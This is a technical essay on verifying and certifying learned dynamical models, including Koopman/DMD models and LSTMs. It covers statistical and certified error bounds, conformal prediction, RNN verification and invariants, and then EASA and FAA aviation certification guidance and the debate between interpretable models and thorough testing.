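Feng and He (2026), in *Safe Data-Driven Control and Dynamical Learning via Constrained Neural Architectures*, calculate how much a fitted Koopman model can amplify disturbances. This test uses only the fitted matrices, so its result would have been the same whatever the simulated vehicle did. Their models passed in all 500 simulated runs, but this doesn't confirm, as they take it to, that the guarantee survives changed conditions.

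A proof about the model is enough when the requirement concerns only the model's output, for example that a learned model on board an aircraft must never advise a climb above a certain rate. The proof also needs an error bound if the requirement is about how the aircraft itself will move.

### Error bounds from a finite amount of data

One source of error bounds is statistics. Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues (2024), in *SafEDMD*, derive such a bound for a version of extended DMD and use it to design a controller. Their model isn't quite linear. It is bilinear, which means that the control inputs can also multiply the lifted state. Their bound has the form

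error ≤ c₁ × (size of the lifted state) + c₂ × (size of the input)

and holds with a probability that the user chooses, such as 95%. The size of the lifted state here means its distance from its value at the resting point. The constants shrink as the number of samples grows and as the time between snapshots gets shorter. Halving the part that depends on the data takes four times as many samples, and raising the probability from 95% to 99% takes five times as many.

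The main advance over earlier finite-data bounds is that this one vanishes at the resting point. In the two-sensor example, with a fixed error of 0.05, the bound on the distance from zero could not fall below 0.47. If the error is instead at most 5% of that distance, the distance is multiplied by at most 0.944 per step, so it is within 0.565 after ten steps and keeps shrinking to zero. A controller meant to bring a system to rest needs this second kind of bound.

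The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The samples must be independent random states, not successive snapshots from one test run. Strässer and colleagues prove the bound for data without noise and expect it to extend to noisy data, but they do not prove this. The chosen functions must also either be complete or have a known error of the same form. This last assumption is the hardest to satisfy for most nonlinear systems, and more data does not remove the error caused by a missing function.

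Strässer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum with two state variables. They used 6,000 samples and described the state by the angle, its rate of change and the sine of the angle. They set both error constants to 0.0003, and the controller's guarantee is only as reliable as that figure. Fitting the model and designing the controller each took less than a second. A standard controller based on an ordinary linear model of the same data failed to stabilise the pendulum. Strässer and colleagues point out that the ordinary linear model has no error guarantee of this kind, so the proof covers only the controller based on their less linear model.

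Their other main example also has only two state variables. Larger systems would be much harder because the work of designing the controller grows with the sixth power of the number of functions, so going from 3 functions to 30 multiplies it by about a million. A follow-up, *Koopman-based control of nonlinear systems with closed-loop guarantees* (2024), extends the approach from stability to performance, such as a limit on how strongly the controlled system amplifies disturbances.

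### Certified approximation

Engineers who know something about the true rule can bound the error directly. Suppose a quantity x between 0 and 1 becomes 0.9x + 0.1x² at each step, and a linear model predicts 0.95x. The model is off by 0.1x² − 0.05x. The size of this error is greatest at x = 1, which gives a proven bound of 0.05 for the whole range.

Measurements alone cannot bound the error everywhere in a region, because the system could behave differently between the measured states. An engineer who also knows how quickly the error can change with distance between states can calculate a bound. For example, suppose the error is at most 0.03 at every measured state, every state in the region is within 0.01 of a measured one, and the error changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. The error is then at most 0.03 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.05 everywhere in the region.

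*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) automates the approach for neural networks. Its program divides the region into boxes and encloses the true rule in each box between two linear functions. A neural-network verifier then searches each box for a state where the network could be wrong by more than the tolerance. If it finds none, the program certifies the box. If it finds one, the program compares the network with the true rule at that state. An error larger than the tolerance is a counterexample. Otherwise, the program splits the box and tries again.

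The largest system they tested was a spacecraft model with seven state variables. For this model, their method certified a network with three layers of 64 cells in 95 seconds, whereas an older method timed out after an hour. Computing time can rise steeply for larger networks. Mathiesen and colleagues compared a network of 4.2 million weights with a network of 67,000 weights trained to imitate it, and the calculation took 89 hours even though the system had only three state variables.

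They also tested a Koopman autoencoder that forecasts 50 steps of a simple nonlinear system. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. This is below the tolerance of 0.1, so ordinary testing would have suggested that the model was accurate enough. In 163 seconds, the method certified 99.03% of the region and found 29 counterexamples where the error exceeded the tolerance. The linear matrix inside the model did not prevent these errors. An engineer could still use the model within the certified part of the region.

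The approach needs linear bounds on the true rule, so it suits a surrogate for known equations better than a model of an aircraft that engineers know only through measurements. Even for a surrogate, the proof shows only that the model matches the equations, which may themselves describe the aircraft inaccurately.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a set of test runs into an error bound with a stated probability. Suppose an engineer runs the real two-sensor structure 100 times from random starts within distance 1 of zero, and the model's forecast for the tenth step is never off by more than 0.2. The next run's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 runs, so the probability that it exceeds 0.2 is at most 1 in 101. The structure therefore has at least a 99% probability of being within 0.328 + 0.2 = 0.528 of zero after ten steps.

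This argument does not use linearity, so it would work equally well for an LSTM. It requires the new run to come from the same random process as the 100 test runs, so it wouldn't apply after the structure has aged, or if someone deliberately chose the worst possible start. It also allows about one run in a hundred to break the bound, and whether an authority would accept that depends on the certification rules.

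In *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2026) combine conformal prediction with a Koopman autoencoder. They calculate the model's reachable set and widen it by a conformal error bound obtained from 100 runs of the simulated system. Without the widening, the set would cover the model but not necessarily the system.

| Simulated system | State variables | Steps | Stated probability | Time (s) |
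|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3 | 100 | 99% | 0.3 |
| Quadcopter moving in a plane | 6 | 100 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Quadcopter in three dimensions | 12 | 200 | 99% | 0.7 |
| One-legged hopping robot | 11 | 225 | 99% | 11.0 |
| Swimming robot | 28 | 400 | 95% | 21.4 |

In tests, the swimming robot stayed inside the widened set in 99.5% of runs, and the other systems did so in every run. For the two robots, the conformal step took nearly all the computing time, and computing the reachable set took at most 0.6 seconds. For the three-dimensional quadcopter, an earlier method by the same group that bounded the nonlinear dynamics directly took 2,153 seconds, about 3,000 times as long. Its guarantee is stronger, though, because it isn't probabilistic.

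### What a learned encoder and decoder add

The method by Nath and colleagues is fast because the middle of the model is linear. A direct calculation over 200 steps must bound a nonlinear rule and a nonlinear controller at every step, or 400 nonlinear functions in a row. In the Koopman model, the forecast for any step passes through only two nonlinear functions, the encoder at the start and the decoder at the end.

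The encoder and decoder, however, are neural networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 cells, and analyzing the matrix doesn't show how they behave. Suppose an engineer proves that the hidden coordinates are within 0.328 of zero after ten steps. If the decoder can magnify differences tenfold, the decoded loads can still differ by 3.28 from the loads decoded at zero. To find out how much the decoder magnifies differences, the engineer needs the same kind of verifier as for any other neural network. Nath and colleagues use one called auto_LiRPA, which bounds each network above and below with linear functions.

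The accurate version of the ditching Koopman model would be harder still to prove safe, because it decodes and re-encodes the loads after every step. A 30-step forecast passes through the encoder and decoder 30 times each, so proving something about it involves much the same difficulty as it does for an RNN.

Choosing the functions by hand avoids most of this. Strässer and colleagues include the state itself in their list of functions, so they can read it off the lifted state without a decoder. But someone has to think of suitable functions, such as the sine of the pendulum's angle.

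### Stability conditions on the weights of an LSTM

LSTMs also have a stability test that takes one short calculation, however long the forecast. Bonassi and colleagues collect such tests for several types of RNN. Suppose that all the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and let F, I and O be the largest values that the forget, input and output gates can take. An LSTM with one layer is stable, in the sense that bounded inputs keep its state bounded and the effect of the starting state fades, if

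F + I × O × ‖U₄‖ < 1

where U₄ is the matrix that feeds the hidden state into the candidate, and ‖U₄‖ is the most that it can stretch a list of numbers.

The old content of the cells can affect the new content in two ways. The forget gate keeps at most a fraction F of it. The old content also passes through the output gate, the matrix U₄ and the input gate, which together multiply it by at most O × ‖U₄‖ × I. With F = 0.9, I = O = 0.6 and ‖U₄‖ = 0.2, the two bounds add up to 0.9 + 0.072 = 0.972, so the content shrinks by at least 2.8% per step, apart from what new inputs add.

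The gate limits come from the weights. For each cell, the engineer adds up the sizes of the weights into its forget gate, then applies σ to the largest sum. A sum of 2.2 gives F = 0.9. But in a layer of 100 cells, each gate has more than 100 incoming weights, and if they average 0.05 in size, F is above 0.993. Since this calculation never gives values below 0.5 for I and O, ‖U₄‖ would have to be less than about 0.03 to pass the test. A stable LSTM can still fail, because the test assumes that every gate is as open as it can be.

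Engineers can deal with this by adding a penalty to the training score whenever the weights violate the condition. Bonassi and colleagues warn that the penalty makes sense only if the real system is also stable, and may otherwise produce a poor model. They also give a stricter condition, under which any two runs with the same inputs end up in the same state. An LSTM that meets this stricter condition has only one resting point for a constant input so, like a linear model, it can't represent the buckling metal strip from the previous section.

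An engineer can also test a network of any size by sampling. The engineer runs the model many times with random inputs and finds the smallest set of a given shape that contains all the outputs. To be 99.9999% confident that a new run has at most a 1% chance of leaving the set, the engineer needs 2,964 runs. This test shows how the LSTM behaves for inputs of that kind but, like the stability test, it doesn't show how much the LSTM differs from the real system.

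### Following a recurrent network step by step

Many safety requirements are more specific than stability. For example, an engineer might want to prove that small sensor errors in one recorded input cannot change how an RNN classifies it. The usual method is to unroll the RNN, writing out each time step as a layer of one deep network, and then pass bounds on the possible values through the layers.

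An RNN's nonlinear functions make it harder to prove safe. If the input v to the function max(0, v) lies between −1 and 1, the output lies between the lines 0.5v and 0.5v + 0.5. Using these lines keeps the calculation linear but adds an uncertainty of 0.5. The recurrent connections carry this uncertainty into the next step, where the function adds more. An RNN's steps also cannot be multiplied together beforehand, as a linear model's can.

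A remedy is to split the calculation into two cases, negative v and positive v, because the function is exactly linear in each. But each split can double the number of cases, and a network with 100 cells and 30 steps has 3,000 places to split. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) cites a proof that a basic form of this problem is NP-complete even for the simplest neural networks, so researchers do not expect a method that is fast in every case.

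Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, therefore split only the few cells that seem to matter most. They applied this to inputs for which the ordinary bounds had just become too loose to prove anything:

| Network | Cells | Steps | Inputs recovered by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN with max(0, ·) | 32 | 8 | 33 of 47 |
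| Simple RNN with max(0, ·) | 128 | 32 | 4 of 50 |
| Simple RNN with tanh | 128 | 45 | 1 of 50 |
| LSTM | 8 | 2 | 38 of 49 |
| LSTM | 32 | 7 | 8 of 50 |

The method worked less well on long sequences, especially for wide networks. A failure means only that the calculation could not determine whether the network is safe. The best ditching LSTM is much larger than the LSTMs in this test and forecasts many more steps.

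Xie and Alanwar tested LSTMs with two layers of width 64. They changed one word in a text and measured how large a change they could prove harmless. With boxes, the provable change fell to about a ten-thousandth of its original size when the word was up to 16 steps from the end, and they could prove nothing at 128 steps. With zonotopes, which are more flexible shapes, it was still at least a tenth of its original size at 512 steps for most texts. A method that carries linear bounds back through the whole network also worked at 64 steps, but each bound took nearly three minutes.

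The boxes failed even though the change's effect on the networks themselves was fading. Xie and Alanwar construct a two-cell LSTM in which the effect of any disturbance dies away, but its boxes settle at a width of at least 0.94, however small the disturbance.

### Invariants

An invariant is a set of states that the model can never leave once it is inside. A single step is enough to prove this, and the result then holds for any number of steps. Consider again the piecewise-linear network from earlier:

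zₜ = 0.5 zₜ₋₁ + 1 − 2 max(0, zₜ₋₁)

If z is between −0.5 and 0, the next value is between 0.75 and 1. If z is between 0 and 1, the next value is between −0.5 and 1. A network that starts between −0.5 and 1 therefore stays in that range forever. Step-by-step bounds that treat the terms of the rule separately widen towards the range from −6 to 2, because they combine the largest value of one term with the smallest value of another, even though those two values cannot occur together.

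The hard part is finding a suitable set. In 2020, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz used invariants to avoid unrolling RNNs built from the function max(0, ·). Xie and Alanwar note, however, that these invariants apply only up to a chosen number of steps. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) instead calculates reachable sets with hybrid zonotopes, which are shapes that can consist of many separate pieces.

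Some recurrent models make invariants easy to find. In minGRU, a simplified relative of the LSTM, the gates depend on the input but not on the hidden state, and each step scales each hidden number separately by a factor between 0 and 1. If that factor never exceeds 0.9 and the input adds or subtracts at most 0.1, a hidden number that starts between −1 and 1 stays there, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. Boxes don't grow needlessly from step to step, because the update doesn't rotate the hidden state. Xie and Alanwar trained small models of this type to classify film reviews with 84% accuracy. For 72% of the reviews, they proved that the classification was correct and would stay correct if words were swapped for synonyms, even after any number of repetitions of another text.

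To get the proof, Xie and Alanwar limited how long these models could retain information. After 4,096 words of other text, the models kept no detectable trace of a review. The LSTM condition also restricts memory, because a forget gate that can come close to 1 uses up almost all of what the condition allows.

### Ease of proof and ease of reading

Proofs about linear models take little computation because many steps combine into one matrix, but the models are readable only when they have few, familiar parts. A small DMD model has both advantages. An engineer can use the same eigenvalue to see how fast a vibration fades and to prove that it does.

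A large model can be hard to interpret but easy to prove stable. Colbrook's lifted model of an oscillator has a matrix of a million entries that no one can interpret, but a computer can test its stability in about a second. The proof can be unreadable too. For a model with 300 state variables, a Lyapunov function can have 45,150 different weights with no physical meaning, but a computer only has to check that the function shrinks as the model runs. Similarly, an LSTM that passes the stability test is no easier to understand than one that fails it.

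Readable rules can also be hard to prove safe. A pilot could understand each of 50 yes-or-no rules in an advisory system, but their answers can combine in about a million billion ways, and a dangerous combination may be hard to find.

For a nonlinear system, keeping the model interpretable can conflict with proving the system safe. A proof about the real system needs a small model error, and engineers often try to reduce that error by adding functions to the lifting or by training an encoder, both of which make the model harder to interpret. A model with only two or three familiar modes is simple enough for colleagues to check by eye, but its error bound may be too wide to prove anything useful about the aircraft.

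## Do certification rules reward an interpretable model?

European aviation guidance gives an interpretable model a small advantage, but only if the model also meets its accuracy requirement. EASA, which approves aircraft designs in the EU, published this guidance in March 2024 as Issue 02 of a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The paper shows companies what evidence EASA is likely to want, and EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects, but it is not law.

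Linear models such as DMD fall under the same guidance as LSTMs, because the concept paper covers machine learning in general. Waller gives regression analysis as an example of machine learning, and DMD regresses each snapshot on the one before it.

### Learning assurance and the operating domain

The usual software standards start from written requirements, which suits neither an LSTM nor a DMD matrix. EASA addresses this with learning assurance, which requires the applicant to show that the developers found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required, generalises to new data and is robust.

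Checking that the tests have run every part of the code is standard for software, but it is also uninformative for both kinds of model. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Multiplying a snapshot by a DMD matrix likewise uses every entry in the matrix.

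Learning assurance starts from the conditions in which the model has to work. EASA calls these the operational domain for the whole system and the operational design domain for the learned part. For example, the operational design domain of a model trained on the ditching simulations could include only calm water, the simulated speeds and the single simulated nose angle.

One way to check the data is to divide the domain into boxes and count the recordings in each. With ten intervals for forward speed and ten for sinking speed, the ditching study's 323 training landings would average about three per box. Adding ten intervals each for nose angle and wave height would increase the number of boxes from 100 to 10,000, and almost all would be empty. A linear model trained on these landings would have the same gaps in its data as an LSTM.

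EASA will also initially limit learned components to assurance levels C and D, whatever type of model they contain. Aviation assigns each component a level based on how severe the effect of a failure could be, from A (catastrophic) to D (minor).

The model must also stay frozen after approval, which removes one of DMD's practical strengths. In the cavity-flow and ship-motion tests, researchers refitted DMD to the latest measurements before every forecast. Refitting it on board an aircraft would probably count as online learning, which EASA does not currently accept.

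### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability by audience. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need a detailed view of how the model works. Operational explainability is for the people who use the system, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, who need timely, task-relevant information that is easy to understand.

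Suppose an onboard model forecasts wing vibration. An engineer would want to know that one mode has a frequency of 11 Hz and a damping ratio of 0.01, while a pilot needs a message such as "wing vibration increasing, reduce speed". A DMD model gives the frequency and damping ratio directly, but someone still has to design the pilot's message, and an LSTM's forecast could trigger the same message.

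The concept paper has four main objectives for explanation during development:

- EXP-01: The applicant lists everyone other than the end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expertise.
- EXP-02: For each of these groups, the applicant describes what the explanations have to achieve. They should at least clarify the link between inputs and outputs, reveal any remaining bias and help to rule out unintended behaviour.
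- EXP-03: The applicant documents the methods that meet these needs, either for the model as a whole or for single outputs.
- EXP-04: The system must provide a level of confidence with its output, based on measurements or on a calculation of the uncertainty.

None of these objectives requires a model that people can read directly. The developer of an LSTM could meet EXP-03 with a separate explanation method, and EASA's examples are mostly methods for networks that process images. The developer of a small DMD model could submit its list of modes instead.

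EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for confidence in a model's performance, and adds that "without this confidence, AI explainability is impractical." In the earlier flutter example, sensor noise made a growing vibration look like a fading one. An engineer who could explain that DMD model completely would still be wrong about whether the wing's vibration was growing.

EASA wants evidence of performance before it gives weight to an explanation, whereas the argument for linear models in certification is that understanding a model helps to get it approved. But EASA also expects explanations to support learning assurance, particularly by helping engineers find unintended behaviour.

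### The advantage for simpler models

The clearest reward for a simple model is in EASA's objective LM-07-SL, which deals with the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error from a model being too simple to follow the true behaviour, and variance is how much the fitted model changes with the training data. Developers usually select the model with the lowest error on validation data, but EASA accepts a simpler model with higher bias if it still meets the performance requirements. Its reasons are that simpler models are usually easier to train, may generalise better and "are easier to explain".

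In the ditching study, the Koopman autoencoder had an average error of 0.025 and the best LSTM had 0.020. Even the Koopman model's 0.025 comes from the version whose dynamics are not truly linear. If the requirement were an error below 0.03, both would pass, and the engineers could choose the Koopman model because its eigenvalues are easier to read. If the requirement were 0.022, only the LSTM would pass, and the Koopman model's interpretability would not make up for its error.

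An opaque model can also create extra work. EASA accepts that it may not always be possible to open the "black box", and expects applicants to deal with the remaining risk by other means. They could, for example, add an independent alarm that takes over when the model's output is implausible. Bezzecchi and colleagues similarly write that meeting EASA's demands may include selecting a more interpretable architecture, and that applicants need additional safety measures where full insight is not achievable. A more interpretable model might therefore need fewer of these measures, but EASA doesn't promise to waive any for a linear model.

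### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a special condition that refers to the rules for small aeroplanes, states that current aircraft specifications do not adequately cover explainability.

EASA published a more general proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, describing it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. The work starts from Issue 02 of the concept paper, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the framework still includes explainability, along with robustness, risk mitigation and human oversight. The main change is that one framework would apply to all sectors of aviation, with requirements that depend on the system's authority and its effect on safety. EASA planned a second proposal for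 2026 to connect this framework to the rules for each sector (Bailey 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*).

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. It also covers systems that act with little or no human involvement. EASA does not single out linear models when it describes the proposal or the draft. The addition of symbolic AI may matter more for interpretability. EASA had already noted in Issue 02 that high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards methods based on explicit knowledge.

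The aviation industry is writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two standards bodies responsible, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. One ballot on an earlier version had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's page, still lists ED-324 as a draft and now gives a target date of 31 December 2026, with supporting reports due in June 2027.

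The first version of the standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after training, at level C or below. DMD fits this description because the next snapshot acts as the label for the current one. The standard leaves out human factors, so it will not define what counts as a good explanation for a pilot.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) focuses more on the finished model than on how developers built it. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the FAA wants applicants to address: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended domain, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to input changes, and completeness of the data. Readability is not among them, although the FAA's roadmap requires that people can understand or oversee AI decisions.

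*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a research report for the FAA, evaluates methods for checking learned systems. These include run-time assurance, in which a separate system monitors the model during operation and can limit or replace its output. The report recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, better ways to manage uncertainty, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. These recommendations apply to both linear and nonlinear models.

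### A DMD model and an LSTM under the same demands

| Demand | DMD model | LSTM | Effect of linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Must cover the operating domain | The same | None |
| Generalisation | Bound from theory or from tests | Usually a bound from tests | Helps only with the theoretical bound |
| Robustness | Sensitivity follows from the matrix | Needs a verifier or many tests | Helps |
| Uncertainty | Simple formula for the effect of sensor errors | Sampling or test errors | Helps a little |
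| Explanation | Modes, if there are few | Separate explanation methods | Helps engineers |
| Monitoring | Checks on inputs, outputs and confidence | The same | None |
| Accuracy | Can be poor for strongly nonlinear systems | Often better with enough data | Can hurt |

Generalisation is where simple models seem to gain most. EASA asks for a numerical limit on how much worse a model could perform in operation than during development. One formula in the concept paper gives this limit as

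gap < √[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of independent training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The VC dimension d measures how flexible the type of model is. For a linear rule that uses ten numbers to decide whether to raise an alarm, d is 11. With 8,510 training examples and δ = 1%, its error rate in operation could be at most about 10 percentage points higher than in training. An LSTM with 124,800 weights would need about 91 million examples for the same limit, if d is roughly equal to the number of weights.

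The comparison is less favourable to linear models in practice. The ditching study had 8,510 training snapshots, but they came from only 323 landings, and snapshots from one landing are not independent. With N = 323, the limit for the linear rule is 39 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful.

EASA also accepts limits on a model's error that are calculated from a separate test set and do not depend on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, 231 independent test landings are enough to show with 99% confidence that the true error rate is at most 10 percentage points above the measured one. The number is the same for a linear rule and an LSTM. The ditching study's 30 test landings would give a margin of 28 points for either model.

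EASA wants developers to keep test data out of the design process. Diez and colleagues did not do this in their ship-motion study, so an applicant would have to repeat their comparison on new data.

Linearity helps more with robustness. For the two-sensor model from earlier, an error of size 0.01 in the readings changes the next forecast by 0.0089, whatever the readings are, so one calculation covers the whole operating domain. An LSTM's sensitivity varies with its state, and EASA notes that formal methods for learned models currently seem limited to local evaluations.

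Linearity also lets testers rule out unintended behaviour in the model completely. If a model multiplies a list of 300 numbers by a matrix, 300 well-chosen test inputs determine its response to every other input, apart from rounding errors. No finite number of tests can do this for an LSTM without further assumptions about how it behaves between the tested inputs. The tests work for the linear model even if nobody can interpret the 90,000 entries of its matrix. If ice builds up on the wing, however, the real vibration may change in a way that the tests can't reveal, because they check only the model.

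DMD also makes it easier to show that training is repeatable. EASA asks whether small changes in the training data or a different random start would produce a different model. DMD has no random start, and engineers can refit a small model in seconds after leaving out some recordings, while each new version of an LSTM needs another round of training. But DMD's results can be repeatable and still wrong, because sensor noise biases the fit.

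Engineers can indicate the uncertainty of a linear model's forecast with a simple formula for how sensor errors affect it. If each reading in the two-sensor model has a typical error of 0.1, the forecast ten steps ahead has an error of 0.033, because the modelled vibration fades. This figure leaves out the error in the model itself. If the model adds an independent error of 0.05 to each quantity at every step, the total error is 0.11. Engineers have to estimate the model's error from data, as they would for an LSTM.

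A DMD model and an LSTM need the same monitoring. The system must check that inputs stay within the approved domain, outputs stay within their performance limits, and confidence stays high enough. It must also record enough data for investigators to reconstruct what happened. If the model is frozen, they could do this by rerunning it on the recorded inputs, as long as the starting state was recorded too.

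### Surrogate models and tool qualification

The ditching models would be used only in the design office, as surrogate models. EASA applies all its learning-assurance objectives to surrogate models and adds two more. Under SU-01, the applicant records how accurate the original simulation is. Under SU-02, the applicant identifies, documents and reduces the additional uncertainty that comes from using a surrogate, which EASA describes as "another step away from reality".

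These errors can build up. If a simulation can underestimate a load by 10% and the surrogate can underestimate the simulation by 5%, the surrogate's load could be 14.5% too low. Preparing the data, such as by blurring pressure peaks in the ditching study, can add uncertainty. An applicant would have to account for all of this whether the surrogate was a DMD model or an LSTM. EASA also warns that strong nonlinearity can make it hard to build a proper surrogate, and this is a bigger problem for a linear surrogate.

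A surrogate may also need tool qualification, a formal demonstration that a tool is reliable enough for its purpose. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

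Suppose a surrogate screens 400 landings, and engineers re-simulate the 20 with the highest predicted loads. The structural analysis then uses loads from the detailed simulation. But nobody has checked the surrogate's results for the other 380 landings, and the worst landing could be one of them.

A limit on the surrogate's error would solve this problem. If the surrogate's predicted peak load is never off by more than 5%, its prediction for the worst landing must be at least 90% (0.95/1.05) of its highest prediction. Engineers can re-simulate every landing at or above that threshold and be sure of including the worst one. If the error can reach 10%, the threshold drops to 82%. A less accurate surrogate therefore requires more simulations, and readable modes do not reduce that number. The surrogate also has to be fast enough to save time overall, which the DMD models in the ditching study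 were not.

### Should high-stakes models be readable or well tested?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know when. The linear copies of recurrent networks described earlier have the same weakness.

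Rudin also argues that a model can be interpretable without being less accurate. For example, a model with a few short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether defendants would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system with a secret formula. Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.

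For the simulated nuclear power plant, the linear model was both more readable and more accurate than the LSTM, so Rudin's rule would favour it. For the ship in high waves, DMD's error was about twice that of the best recurrent network, so the rule would not exclude the network. Rudin argues for interpretable models in general, and a DMD model with thousands of modes might not count as one.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that current explanation methods cannot show whether a model's decision about a particular patient is right. A heat map can mark the part of a chest X-ray that influenced the result, but doctors still have to guess what the model used there, and may assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend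 thorough validation instead. The philosopher Alex John London made a related point in 2019, noting that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

Both sides, including Rudin, distrust explanations that people add to a black box afterwards. They disagree about whether to replace the black box with a readable model or to keep it and rely on testing.

A well-known medical case shows a weakness of testing. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model trained on hospital records that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because the hospital had given these patients more intensive care. A test on more records from the same hospital would have confirmed the pattern, but relying on the pattern to send patients with asthma home could have killed them. Researchers found the problem because one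 of the models trained on the data was made of rules they could read.

They recognised the mistake because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A vibration engineer may similarly notice that a mode of a steel beam has an impossible frequency, but is much less likely to notice a fault in one of 140 modes of an ocean current, or a damping ratio that is wrong but plausible. Reading the model and testing it can therefore reveal different faults, which is a reason to do both. The apartment-price experiments suggest that reading works better for people who study a model before it is approved than for those who use it case by case.

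Testing alone also becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. For large aircraft, the usual design target for a catastrophic failure condition is less than one occurrence in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years of continuous operation. Engineers therefore need other evidence, such as proofs, backup systems and analysis of the design. A linear model could help here because its properties are easier to prove, even if people can't interpret it. However, EASA's current limits rule out learned models where a failure could be catastrophic.

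In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues explore another approach, which organises the safety case around "overarching properties". Roughly, developers must show that they have specified the right behaviour, that the system behaves as specified, and that anything else it contains does no unacceptable harm. A readable model could supply some of the evidence, but the properties do not require one.

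### The EU's AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limits. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Neither article requires a linear model or lets a provider trade accuracy for transparency.

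These articles do not apply directly to aircraft. The Act requires EU lawmakers to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules, and NPA 2025-07 is meant to do this. The articles can apply directly to a power station if the model is a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act as passed in 2024 set them to apply to such uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as machinery from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

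Linearity could matter more to whether the Act applies at all. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines place some uses of linear regression outside the legal definition of an AI system because they amount to basic data processing. A simple DMD model might be excluded for the same reason. But the guidelines also exclude some machine learning that speeds up established physical simulations, so an LSTM surrogate might be excluded as well. The guidelines are not binding, and a model outside the Act would still have to meet the safety rules of its own industry.

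### Has an approval ever depended on linearity?

No published approval of a learned model appears to have depended on the model being linear. One of the best-documented cases in aviation concerns a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace system that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, using a compact network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Because the pilot makes the decision, the system is at level D, the lowest of levels A to D.

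Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results. The two then agreed on a method for Collins to show that the system meets the rules, and the FAA recorded the method in an approved document. Approval of a product is a later step. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention an interpretation of the network's weights among the evidence. They also report that several companies had applied to EASA, which expected to give its first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

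Linear models without machine learning have a much longer history in certification. Engineers routinely use them to show that an aircraft is free from flutter, and the standard quantities are frequency and damping. A DMD model of wing vibration would also produce frequencies and damping values, which specialists at the authority already know how to check. But the older models start from the known mass and stiffness of the aircraft, and engineers compare them with vibration tests on the ground and in flight. A DMD model would need comparable evidence that its damping values are right.
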